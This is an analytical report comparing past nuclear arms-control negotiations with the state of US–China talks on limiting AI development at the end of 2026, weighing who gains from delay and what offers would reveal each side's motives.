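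American officials had to explain why they had accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, argues that the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers, while the Soviet total was still growing. On this view, the agreement kept the Soviet advantage from growing. The notes also list a specific freeze on the largest Soviet missiles as an American gain.

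The United States also kept its advantage in weapons the agreement did not limit. It was fitting its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, known as MIRVs. According to the briefing notes, these would raise the main American land-based force from about 1,100 warheads to 2,100 without new silos. *SALT Treaties* adds that the agreement did not cover bombers or American weapons based near the Soviet Union, and that the United States was well ahead in both.

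The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on MIRVs in 1970, and each proposed a version that suited its own position. The United States, which had already tested MIRVs, offered to ban further tests and deployment, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union was behind, so it wanted to ban production and deployment but still allow testing. Neither accepted the other's version.

Verification also influenced the result. Satellites could count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, so the negotiators limited only what satellites could count. Later treaties let inspectors in to count warheads, although according to Baker, the host country could cover the warheads to keep inspectors from learning too much about them.

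Leaving MIRVs out of the SALT I agreement helped the United States, which led in the technology, for only a few years. The Soviet Union began to deploy its own in the mid-1970s, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads.

SALT I fits the idea that a laggard will sign once it has caught up, at least in what the agreement limits. By 1972 the Soviet Union was ahead in launchers and the United States was ahead in warheads, so both could accept a freeze on launchers. Satellite verification made this bargain possible, but it is harder to show that it led to a quick agreement, since satellites had been in use for years before the talks began.

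### The fissile material cut-off, since 1995

Nuclear weapons need fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A treaty to end its production for weapons would stop stockpiles from growing. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva, agreed on a mandate to negotiate one. More than thirty years later, its members have not begun serious talks on a text.

For much of the first decade, they disagreed over whether to negotiate about weapons in space at the same time. Since then, Pakistan has been the main obstacle. The conference decides by consensus, so one member can stop it from starting work. The Pacific Forum describes Pakistan doing this in a dispute over the year's programme.

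Pakistan objects that halting production of fissile material would lock in India's advantage. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014) reports that Pakistan's ambassador, Zamir Akram, opposes a treaty that covers only future production, because India has larger existing stocks. Another Pakistani official told a meeting that such a treaty would freeze "the existing asymmetries", according to Dawn. Pakistan's position had hardly changed by October 2024, when its deputy permanent representative to the United Nations again called a production-only treaty a non-starter, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *Pakistan rejects as ‘flawed’ proposed treaty banning production of fissile material*.

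Uncertainty about inspections does not explain this refusal. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected civilian nuclear plants for about half a century, measuring the material, confirming the layout of buildings and monitoring them with cameras. Baker finds no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under the agency's standard safeguards. Secret plants are a more serious problem, since Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built some without the agency noticing. The agency later gained wider powers to look for them. The methods have therefore been tested, though India and Pakistan have not accepted them for their military plants.

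In February 2010 the conference's secretary-general, Sergei Ordzhonikidze, asked how starting work could harm any country's security when nobody had yet discussed the first article of a treaty (UN Geneva 2010). His question is a good one, because Pakistan could still have blocked the final text under the consensus rule. But refusing would probably have been harder later, since rejecting a finished treaty that almost everyone else supported would attract more blame than holding up an agenda.

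Independent News Pakistan reports that Pakistan also claims India is about to expand its production greatly. This seems to weaken Pakistan's case for waiting, because a laggard that expects the leader to extend its lead should want production to stop at once. Pakistan might be exaggerating, or it might be worried about material that the treaty would not cover. Dawn reports that Pakistan wants India's entire civilian nuclear power programme under safeguards. If India could later turn plutonium from power reactors into weapons, its advantage would keep growing after a cut-off, just as the leader's can under an AI treaty that limits chips but not algorithms.

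India and Pakistan have both continued to produce fissile material. Pakistan complained to a United Nations meeting in 2025 that a production cut-off would be "cost-free for its proponents". The complaint is reasonable. Several of the states most in favour had already stopped production because they had more material than they needed. A cut-off would require Pakistan to give up production it still wanted, which those states would not have to do.

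### What the comparison supports

The table leaves out most of the detail but makes the pattern easier to see.

| Negotiation | Who led, and in what | Verification | Who delayed, and the stated reason | Building in the meantime | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States, the only country with bombs | Untested | Soviet Union wanted a ban before controls; United States wanted controls before a ban | United States enlarged its stockpile; Soviet Union built its first bomb | Nothing; the plan failed |
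| Test ban, 1958–63 | United States, in weapons design | Agreed by experts, never built | Soviet Union objected to foreign staff and frequent visits; United States said the network would miss small tests | A three-year pause, then many tests by both | Dropping underground tests from the ban |
| SALT I, 1969–72 | United States in warheads and bombers; Soviet Union in launchers by the end | Satellites already in use | Soviet Union was slow to agree to talks; United States cited the invasion of Czechoslovakia | Soviet Union added about 500 ICBMs; United States added warheads | Rough parity, with each side ahead in something |
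| Fissile material cut-off, since 1995 | India over Pakistan, in stocks | Tested in civilian plants | Pakistan said existing stocks must count | Both kept producing | Nothing so far |

In three of the four cases, the laggard resisted terms that would have preserved the other side's lead. The Soviet Union would not accept the United States keeping its bombs while controls were being built, Pakistan will not stop producing fissile material while India has more of it, and the Soviet Union accepted a freeze on launchers only when it was no longer behind. The test ban is the exception, since the Soviet Union was behind and asked for a halt to testing. Soviet leaders may have thought the United States would gain more from further tests, or cared about other things, such as fallout and world opinion.

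Having verification tools ready did not reliably shorten the talks. SALT I took 30 months with satellites in place, and the test ban took 57 months with a verification system that existed only on paper. But the fissile material cut-off talks have been stuck for three decades, although inspectors know how to check a declared plant. A laggard that dislikes the terms can refuse them however good the inspections are, especially if it loses little by refusing.

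The evidence better supports the idea that once verification is available, the parties argue over the terms of a deal. After the Geneva scientists agreed that a nuclear test ban could be verified, the diplomats argued over who would staff the control posts and how many inspections to allow. With satellites available, the SALT negotiators argued over which weapons to count. Pakistan argues about existing stocks of fissile material and hardly mentions inspectors. In each case the parties still disagreed about who would come out ahead, but they were arguing over a more definite scheme.

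The two negotiations that succeeded also both ended with limits that each side could check without entering the other's territory. If the same is true of AI, the first agreement would cover only what satellites and power meters can detect, and a side that was ahead in anything else would keep its lead.

Four cases can't show how often any of this happens. The Soviet Union was the laggard in three of them, so behaviour that seems typical of laggards may partly reflect one unusually secretive government. In none of the cases was the leader clearly extending its lead in what the treaty would limit, so they offer little evidence about whether such a leader would stall. Other conditions also changed along with readiness. By 1972, for example, both superpowers had lived through the Cuban missile crisis and had enough weapons to strike back after an attack, either of which might explain SALT I better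 than satellites do. These negotiations are also well known partly because they went dramatically right or wrong. Talks that failed quietly and early are harder to find, and they may have been quite different.

### Domestic politics and distrust

Some historians would explain these delays without much reference to who was gaining. Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan would have failed even without some of the causes that contributed to its failure. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives liked him, then came to regret it. During the same months, Congress was fighting over whether civilians or the military should control atomic energy at home, and this split the supporters of international control along party lines. The scientists who had campaigned for an international plan spent much of their energy on the bill about domestic control.

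Baruch also made it hard for himself to compromise by telling the American public that abolishing the veto was essential. Critics pointed out that abolishing it would hardly matter, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could act against it whatever the Security Council decided.

Distrust was also growing between the American and Soviet governments. They were quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, the Americans had discovered Soviet spies in their atomic programme, and the Soviets resented the sudden end of American wartime aid. Distrust can delay a deal even when neither side expects better terms later, and ready verification should help most then. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have satisfied both governments in 1946. Inspections intrusive enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his state's survival.

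These explanations overlap with the one based on the gap. American officials negotiated poorly partly because they felt no urgency, and they felt none because they expected to stay ahead. The United States Institute of Peace's *Bleak Outlook for 2011 Conference on Disarmament* attributes Pakistan's refusal to strategic concerns about India, but Pakistani diplomats also complain bitterly of unfair treatment, because the countries that control nuclear exports lifted their restrictions on trade with India and kept them for Pakistan. That complaint is also about how the gap will change, since a country that can import fuel for its power stations can save its own uranium for weapons.

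Someone judging a new case should therefore ask whether a government would still delay if the gap stayed the same. Stalin probably would have, since he wanted his own bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. Pakistan's case is less clear. It says it would negotiate if the treaty covered existing stocks, but it risks little by saying this while the countries with the largest stocks refuse to include them.

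### How AI differs

The greatest difference between nuclear arms talks and AI talks is speed. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one 49 months later. The current American lead in AI is probably less than a fifth as long. During the SALT talks, the number of Soviet ICBMs grew by about half. At the rate Gan assumes, computing power would grow 32-fold during talks of the same length and more than 700-fold during talks as long as those on the test ban, so the figures under negotiation would be out of date before the talks ended.

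Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to strike back after any attack, extra ones add little, which made it easier for the United States to accept fewer launchers than the Soviet Union in 1972. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point at which further advances in AI stop adding strategic value. Without one, a laggard has more reason to fear a permanent disadvantage, and a leader has more reason to keep going.

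The nuclear treaties also relied on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors could tell them apart because they carried different warheads. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will do harm. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, lists further difficulties, including how quickly AI changes and how many organisations develop it. These objections count for less if a treaty limits chips.

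Private companies would have a much larger part in an AI agreement than they had in the nuclear test talks of 1958. The American and Soviet governments owned their weapons and could stop testing by giving an order. AI companies have customers, investors and trade secrets, and their governments would be asking them to give up income. The companies would probably lobby over the terms, and a government that wanted to stall could blame them for the delay.

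The companies' worries about competition have a precedent in the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, when countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. According to Baker, it was critical that countries with the weapons accepted inspections of their own commercial plants, although the treaty did not require it. Some industrial interests still got their way, including major uranium producers, which opposed checks on mining, and Japan, which pushed for especially strict secrecy rules for inspectors. A leader in AI could make a similar offer by opening some of its own companies' data centres first. That would reveal some secrets, but it would make a laggard's claim that inspections were a trick to hold back its industry harder to believe.

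Baker concludes that if engineers develop secure and affordable ways to check chips, verifying limits on large training runs would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. He also finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites in 1972, let inspectors visit intermediate-range missiles from 1988, and extended inspections to their more important long-range missiles under START I in the 1990s. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

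In these cases, governments signed a limited deal before they had complete verification, learned from it what inspectors could do without causing harm, and asked for more inspection in the next deal. This process took about twenty years. The 18 months of rapid AI progress in Gan's scenario would leave time for one round at most.

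## Judging the United States–China case at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had publicly proposed a limit on AI development to the other. They had agreed to hold a dialogue, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these agreements capped chips, training runs or research, so restraint talks had not begun. A government that wants to stall only has to avoid starting talks, as Pakistan has done with fissile material.

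### The American government and the laboratories

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles much of the contact with China on AI, stated the administration's position on 8 September, saying "We can't pause." President Trump rejected a slowdown a few days later. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes him as saying that the United States was ahead of China "and, frankly, I want to keep it that way". He blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

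Trump sounded more open to rules after he met Xi Jinping in November. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which would presumably include a treaty with inspectors.

Earlier in 2026 the administration cited national security to block the release of powerful new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies complied until it reversed the orders, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. So it will hold back an American model when it sees a specific danger, but it objects to a general slowdown that might end the country's lead.

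People at the American AI laboratories are more willing to slow down. In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI's head of research and Meta AI's chief scientist also signed. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, did not sign, but he said the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. The signatories were asking for something like ready verification, but they did not say when anyone should use it.

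Amodei's essay of 12 September went further, but it tied any slowdown to an American lead that he wanted to be "as large as possible" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). Besides the ban on chip sales, he asked Washington to withhold chipmaking equipment, stop smuggling, and prevent Chinese companies from renting computing power in other countries (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Two months later the Commerce Department restricted such rentals. It must look to Beijing as though the half of the plan that holds China back is becoming law while the half that slows American companies is still voluntary.

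Anthropic and OpenAI have slowed down a little on their own. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that Amodei and Altman each published an essay about this on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, partly to fix security problems. Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed its work "at a real competitive cost". If Anthropic's delay set American progress back by a full six weeks, it would use up about a fifth of a six-to-eight-month lead. The true figure is probably lower because other work continued. Both accounts come from the companies.

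### China's government and its advisers

On 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied to Amodei, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) presents this as a response to Amodei's demand for continued limits on chip sales. The ministry did not say what sort of slowdown, if any, China would accept.

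In an editorial, the state newspaper China Daily compared Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who had endorsed the essay, to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list. "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," it wrote, according to The Straits Times. It also called for the United States and China to cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone.

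*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real* (Global Times, 2026) focused on the companies' motives, pointing out that those whose executives called for a slowdown were also expanding their computing power, releasing new models and preparing to sell shares. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst interviewed for the article, predicted that "no company will actually slow down". The November essays suggest he was at least partly wrong, though six weeks is a short time to judge by.

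On the day of the Foreign Ministry's reply, the Standardisation Administration of China published an updated safety framework, drafted under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework described a tendency in AI towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones, and said that the possibility of AI developing beyond human control "demands attention and vigilance". Amodei had based much of his case on the same danger two days earlier.

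The most detailed Chinese response came on 2 December at a forum in Hong Kong hosted by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore (谢, 2026, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*). Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said, "Development is paramount." He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the South China Morning Post's report of his remarks.

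Other speakers emphasized different points. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace of AI. He compared AI to civil aviation, which has strict safety rules and still innovates, and called for mandatory reporting of incidents. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it.

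Gao would make an exception and restrict AI that changes its own goals. This is close to Amodei's proposal, in his latest essay, for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. If the two countries agreed on a common limit, it might begin with systems like these, although inspectors would struggle to check it.

Only the Foreign Ministry's statement and the safety framework are official positions. Chinese newspapers and scholars work within limits set by the government, but they may argue for what they want the government to do.

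### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met for government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks, but the Chinese raised export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser at the time, has said that Beijing sees proposed limits as a trap. Later in 2024, Xi and Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

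Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. Bessent wanted it to produce a "protocol" that would keep powerful models away from terrorists and other groups outside government control. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere.

The two sides held their first session on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Tariffs were on the agenda of the same round. Combining the two subjects might eventually make it easier to exchange chips for restraint, but a quarrel over trade could also interrupt the AI talks.

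After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that neither side had defined what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also announced a round in November.

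The two governments described the agenda differently. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's summary mentioned only the risks and benefits of AI. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a date for the next round. Nor had they said who would staff the incident channel or what a government should do when it received an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worried that one side might mistake a technical accident for an attack.

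It is doubtful that the November round took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. But according to Kanchwala, the South China Morning Post reported that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting there. Lower-ranking officials may have met without announcing it. The status of the dialogue and the incident channel was still unclear in early December.

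The main result from Shenzhen was the agreement on human involvement in military decisions. Bessent announced it on television the next day, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks. It broadens Xi and Biden's 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But it doesn't call for either side to build less, and Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition".

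### Four explanations for China's refusal

China may be stalling until it has caught up. It may not believe in the danger. It may refuse to discuss limits while American chip controls stand, or it may object to terms that others drafted without it. These explanations would call for different American responses, so it matters how well each fits the evidence.

Many Chinese officials and businesspeople seem to think they can catch up. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, believes China is close enough to the United States to expect to do so. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) argues that a country closing the gap this quickly has little reason to agree to a slowdown. In February, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described Chinese leaders as confident that even if the United States reaches a major advance first, Chinese industry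 will soon catch up, as it did with electric cars and smartphones.

This confidence is weaker evidence of stalling than it seems. If Chinese leaders think arriving second would do them little harm, as Chan suggests, they may see no need for a deal now or later. The timing of Gao's remarks also counts slightly against stalling. The gap had probably begun to widen by December, so if China was only waiting for the gap to close, it should have become more interested in a freeze. Gao was no more receptive than the Foreign Ministry had been in September, though he speaks only for himself and may not think the gap is widening.

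Gao's ranking of development above all else supports disbelief as an explanation, as do reports from the Chinese industry. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, finds that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority. Gong said AI was an engineering system built by humans, not an uncontrollable force of nature.

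But Chinese institutions have taken the extreme risks seriously enough to study them, most clearly in the September safety framework. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how prominent Chinese experts set up an AI safety association, though it faces substantial obstacles at home. Chinese leaders seem more likely to believe that the danger is real but not urgent enough to justify stopping.

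Chip controls have come up at almost every stage. Chinese officials raised them in Geneva, and in July Xi objected to the "overstretching" of national security, according to *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026). People the Asia Society's researchers met in Shanghai complained more about export controls and blacklists than about tariffs. The gesture they requested most often was the removal of Chinese companies from Washington's Entity List, which restricts what those companies can buy from American suppliers. China has a sound reason to link chip controls to AI limits, because even a generous shared limit is of little use to a country that cannot get chips.

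However, the controls have not stopped all cooperation. Washington tightened its rules on 16 November, and three days later Xi still agreed with Trump that military AI decisions should involve humans. Chinese companies also don't seem eager to buy every chip they can get. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent reports a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the best chip that China may buy with a licence. He attributes this to China's efforts to build its own supply. If he is right, allowing more sales of the same chip would gain Washington very little.

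The most direct objection from China Daily's writers was that China had been left out. Xi has also urged the United Nations to take a leading role in regulating AI, and China has a veto in its Security Council and many sympathetic governments in its General Assembly. Amodei's plan was an American executive's proposal for American companies, and it included limits on China. But nothing prevents China from publishing its own terms, and if it objected only to how the plan was drafted, it would presumably have started a draft by now.

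The best-supported explanations for China's reluctance to negotiate are the chip controls and its own exclusion, partly because they match what Chinese officials say in public. But those statements are limited evidence, since a country that was behind and stalling would choose the same respectable complaints. The explanation that fits the evidence worst is that China sees no danger at all.

Some of these motives also reinforce each other. If Chinese leaders doubted that the danger was near, even a modest hope of catching up would be enough for them to consider waiting worthwhile.

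### Why the United States also refuses

The same explanations can be tested against Washington's behaviour. If the American government were waiting for better terms, it would need some idea of how large a lead would be enough. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States should be before it slowed down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes from their policies that they implicitly want the largest lead possible.

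A government that sets no target for its lead will never reach one. Qian thinks the problem is largely psychological, because Americans keep describing China as "catching up" even though tests have shown Chinese models behind throughout the past year. When the tests are reassuring, people worry that the tests missed something, such as a secret Chinese advantage. If Qian is right, doubling the American lead would not make Washington any more willing to sign.

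Trump may also expect to win. After Shenzhen he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred term. If he believes this, he has no reason to settle for a fixed share. Bessent also argues that American laboratories must stay at the frontier to defend the country against cyberattacks carried out with Chinese models.

Disbelief in the danger explains only part of the American position. According to VOA, Trump calls the technology "almost completely good" but adds that "we have to watch it". His administration's decision to hold back two companies' models also suggests that officials take some dangers seriously.

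At least in public, Amodei worries more about Chinese cheating than the administration does. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. Bessent, Johnson and Trump have mostly argued that the United States should stay ahead. That objection would apply even to a deal with perfect inspections. Some members of Congress disagree. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants an urgent pause in advanced AI development, but her party did not control the House in 2026.

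American motives are somewhat easier to read than Chinese ones because American officials state them openly. They want to keep the lead, and they have not said how large a lead they would need before bargaining. This is closer to refusal than to stalling. It also makes any American offer of a freeze look temporary to Beijing, as something Washington would abandon once it could do better.

### Who gains from delay in December 2026

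The American lead on public models is about six to eight months and has probably begun to widen since the summer. Neither government has proposed terms, so any verdict depends on the terms one assumes. A freeze in place is the natural starting point because Chinese critics suspect Americans of wanting one.

The table uses the earlier invented example, in which a freeze signed today would give the United States 65 points and China 35. It includes the 3 points each side loses by racing for another year, and the last two columns add a 10% risk of catastrophe.

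| Split a year from now (US to China) | US, no risk | China, no risk | US, 10% risk | China, 10% risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70 to 30, the lead grows slightly | 67 | 27 | 60 | 24 |
| 65 to 35, no change | 62 | 32 | 55.5 | 28.5 |
| 50 to 50, China catches up | 47 | 47 | 42 | 42 |

If its lead grows slightly, the United States gains two points by waiting, but only if it sees no danger in another year of racing. If it sees a 10% risk, it loses five points. China gains by waiting only if it closes much of the gap. On the evidence from autumn 2026, China would do better to sign a freeze soon, before the new American chip rules take full effect.

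Neither government appears to see it this way. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", and Trump says that the United States leads "by a lot". Chinese state media have reported throughout the autumn that the gap has almost closed. Given these beliefs, both governments wait. In the example with risk, if both are wrong and the split stays at 65 to 35, the delay leaves the United States 9.5 points worse off and China 6.5.

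In December 2026, the United States has the better case for delay, but the case is weak and disappears if the danger of racing is at all serious. China probably loses from delay if the deal would be a freeze. If the deal instead set a common ceiling below the present American level, China would have good reason to sign at once, especially if it also gained access to chips, and the United States would have strong reason to refuse. This verdict could change quickly. If the next Chinese flagship models arrived on time and came close to the American ones, China would again have the better case for waiting.

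Having verification ready would change little now, because neither government gives the difficulty of inspection as its main reason for refusing. It would matter more to the people who signed the July petition, and it would remove an excuse that either government could use later. It could also lead to an earlier freeze if a frightening accident made both leaders suddenly want one.

There is also little sign of a rush. Chinese companies hurried to buy H20s in early 2025, but they have not been ordering H200s. Both countries are building data centres as fast as they can, but they would do so even with no prospect of a treaty.

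The voluntary slowdown at Anthropic and OpenAI gives China extra time without requiring anything in return, so it slightly reduces China's incentive to sign an agreement. It may still be worthwhile for safety, and it gives American negotiators an answer to the charge that American companies want everyone else to slow down while they keep going.

The Baruch Plan is the closest match among the earlier negotiations, since both sides then also expected time to favour them. But the 1958 talks on nuclear testing, which began with a meeting of scientists, are a more useful model. Kyle Chan similarly suggested to EconoTimes that cooperation could begin with exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. The two governments could do this while still disagreeing about which side was gaining.

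### Acts that would tell the explanations apart

Making China an offer and seeing how it responds would be more informative than official statements, which alone will not settle why either side refuses. The table lists what to expect under each explanation.

| Offer or event | China is stalling | China doubts the danger | Chip controls are the obstacle | China objects to being left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
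| A verification pilot that both sides design | Joins slowly | Sees no need for it | Asks for chips first | Joins |
| An invitation to name acceptable terms | Stays vague or wants a late start | Offers incident reporting but no caps | Asks Washington to lift controls | Writes a draft |
| Washington removes some companies from the Entity List | Accepts and asks for more | Does not change its position | Begins to discuss limits | Changes little |
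| The American lead grows through 2027 | Becomes more interested in a freeze | Does not change its position | Complains more about the controls | Does not change its position |

A verification pilot would be the cheapest of these tests. Suppose an American official considers the four explanations equally likely. The official guesses that China would join a jointly designed pilot 70% of the time if it objected mainly to being left out, 30% if it was stalling, and 20% under either of the others. If China joined, the probability that it objected mainly to being left out would rise from 25% to 50%. If China refused, that probability would fall to about 12%, and the other three would each rise to between 27% and 31%. A refusal would therefore make exclusion a less likely explanation but would do little to distinguish the other three.

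Taking a few companies off the Entity List would make it easier to tell the remaining explanations apart. The people who asked for this in Shanghai described it as a small concession for Washington and highly symbolic for Beijing. If Chinese officials responded by discussing limits, the chip controls had probably been the obstacle. If they accepted the step and only asked for another concession, the official would have to take stalling or disbelief more seriously. Washington could reverse the step, although American critics would object to making it at all.

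If China voluntarily declared its chip stocks, that would be strong evidence that it isn't stalling, because the declaration would expose any smuggled chips and any bluff about catching up. But few governments would declare their stocks before agreeing on anything else, so China's silence about its stocks is almost no evidence that it is stalling.

Chinese law offers another test. China has no comprehensive AI law, but Beijing confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one. If that law restricted self-improving systems inside China, it would be hard to argue that Chinese leaders did not believe in the danger. A law that covered only deepfakes and chatbots would suggest that the September framework had little influence.

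The United States could be tested in similar ways. If it is waiting for better terms, it should be able to say how many months of lead would be enough, or at least what it would offer China once it had that lead. If it mainly fears cheating, it should be funding verification research on the scale that IFP proposes and offering to open an American data centre to a trial inspection. An administration that did neither, and kept raising the lead it considered safe, would be trying to win the race.

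Both governments could start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report to each other, as Gong wants. This would not slow down either country or reveal where it keeps its chips. If they still have no agreed list of reportable accidents by the middle of 2027, negotiations on limiting AI development are probably a long way off.
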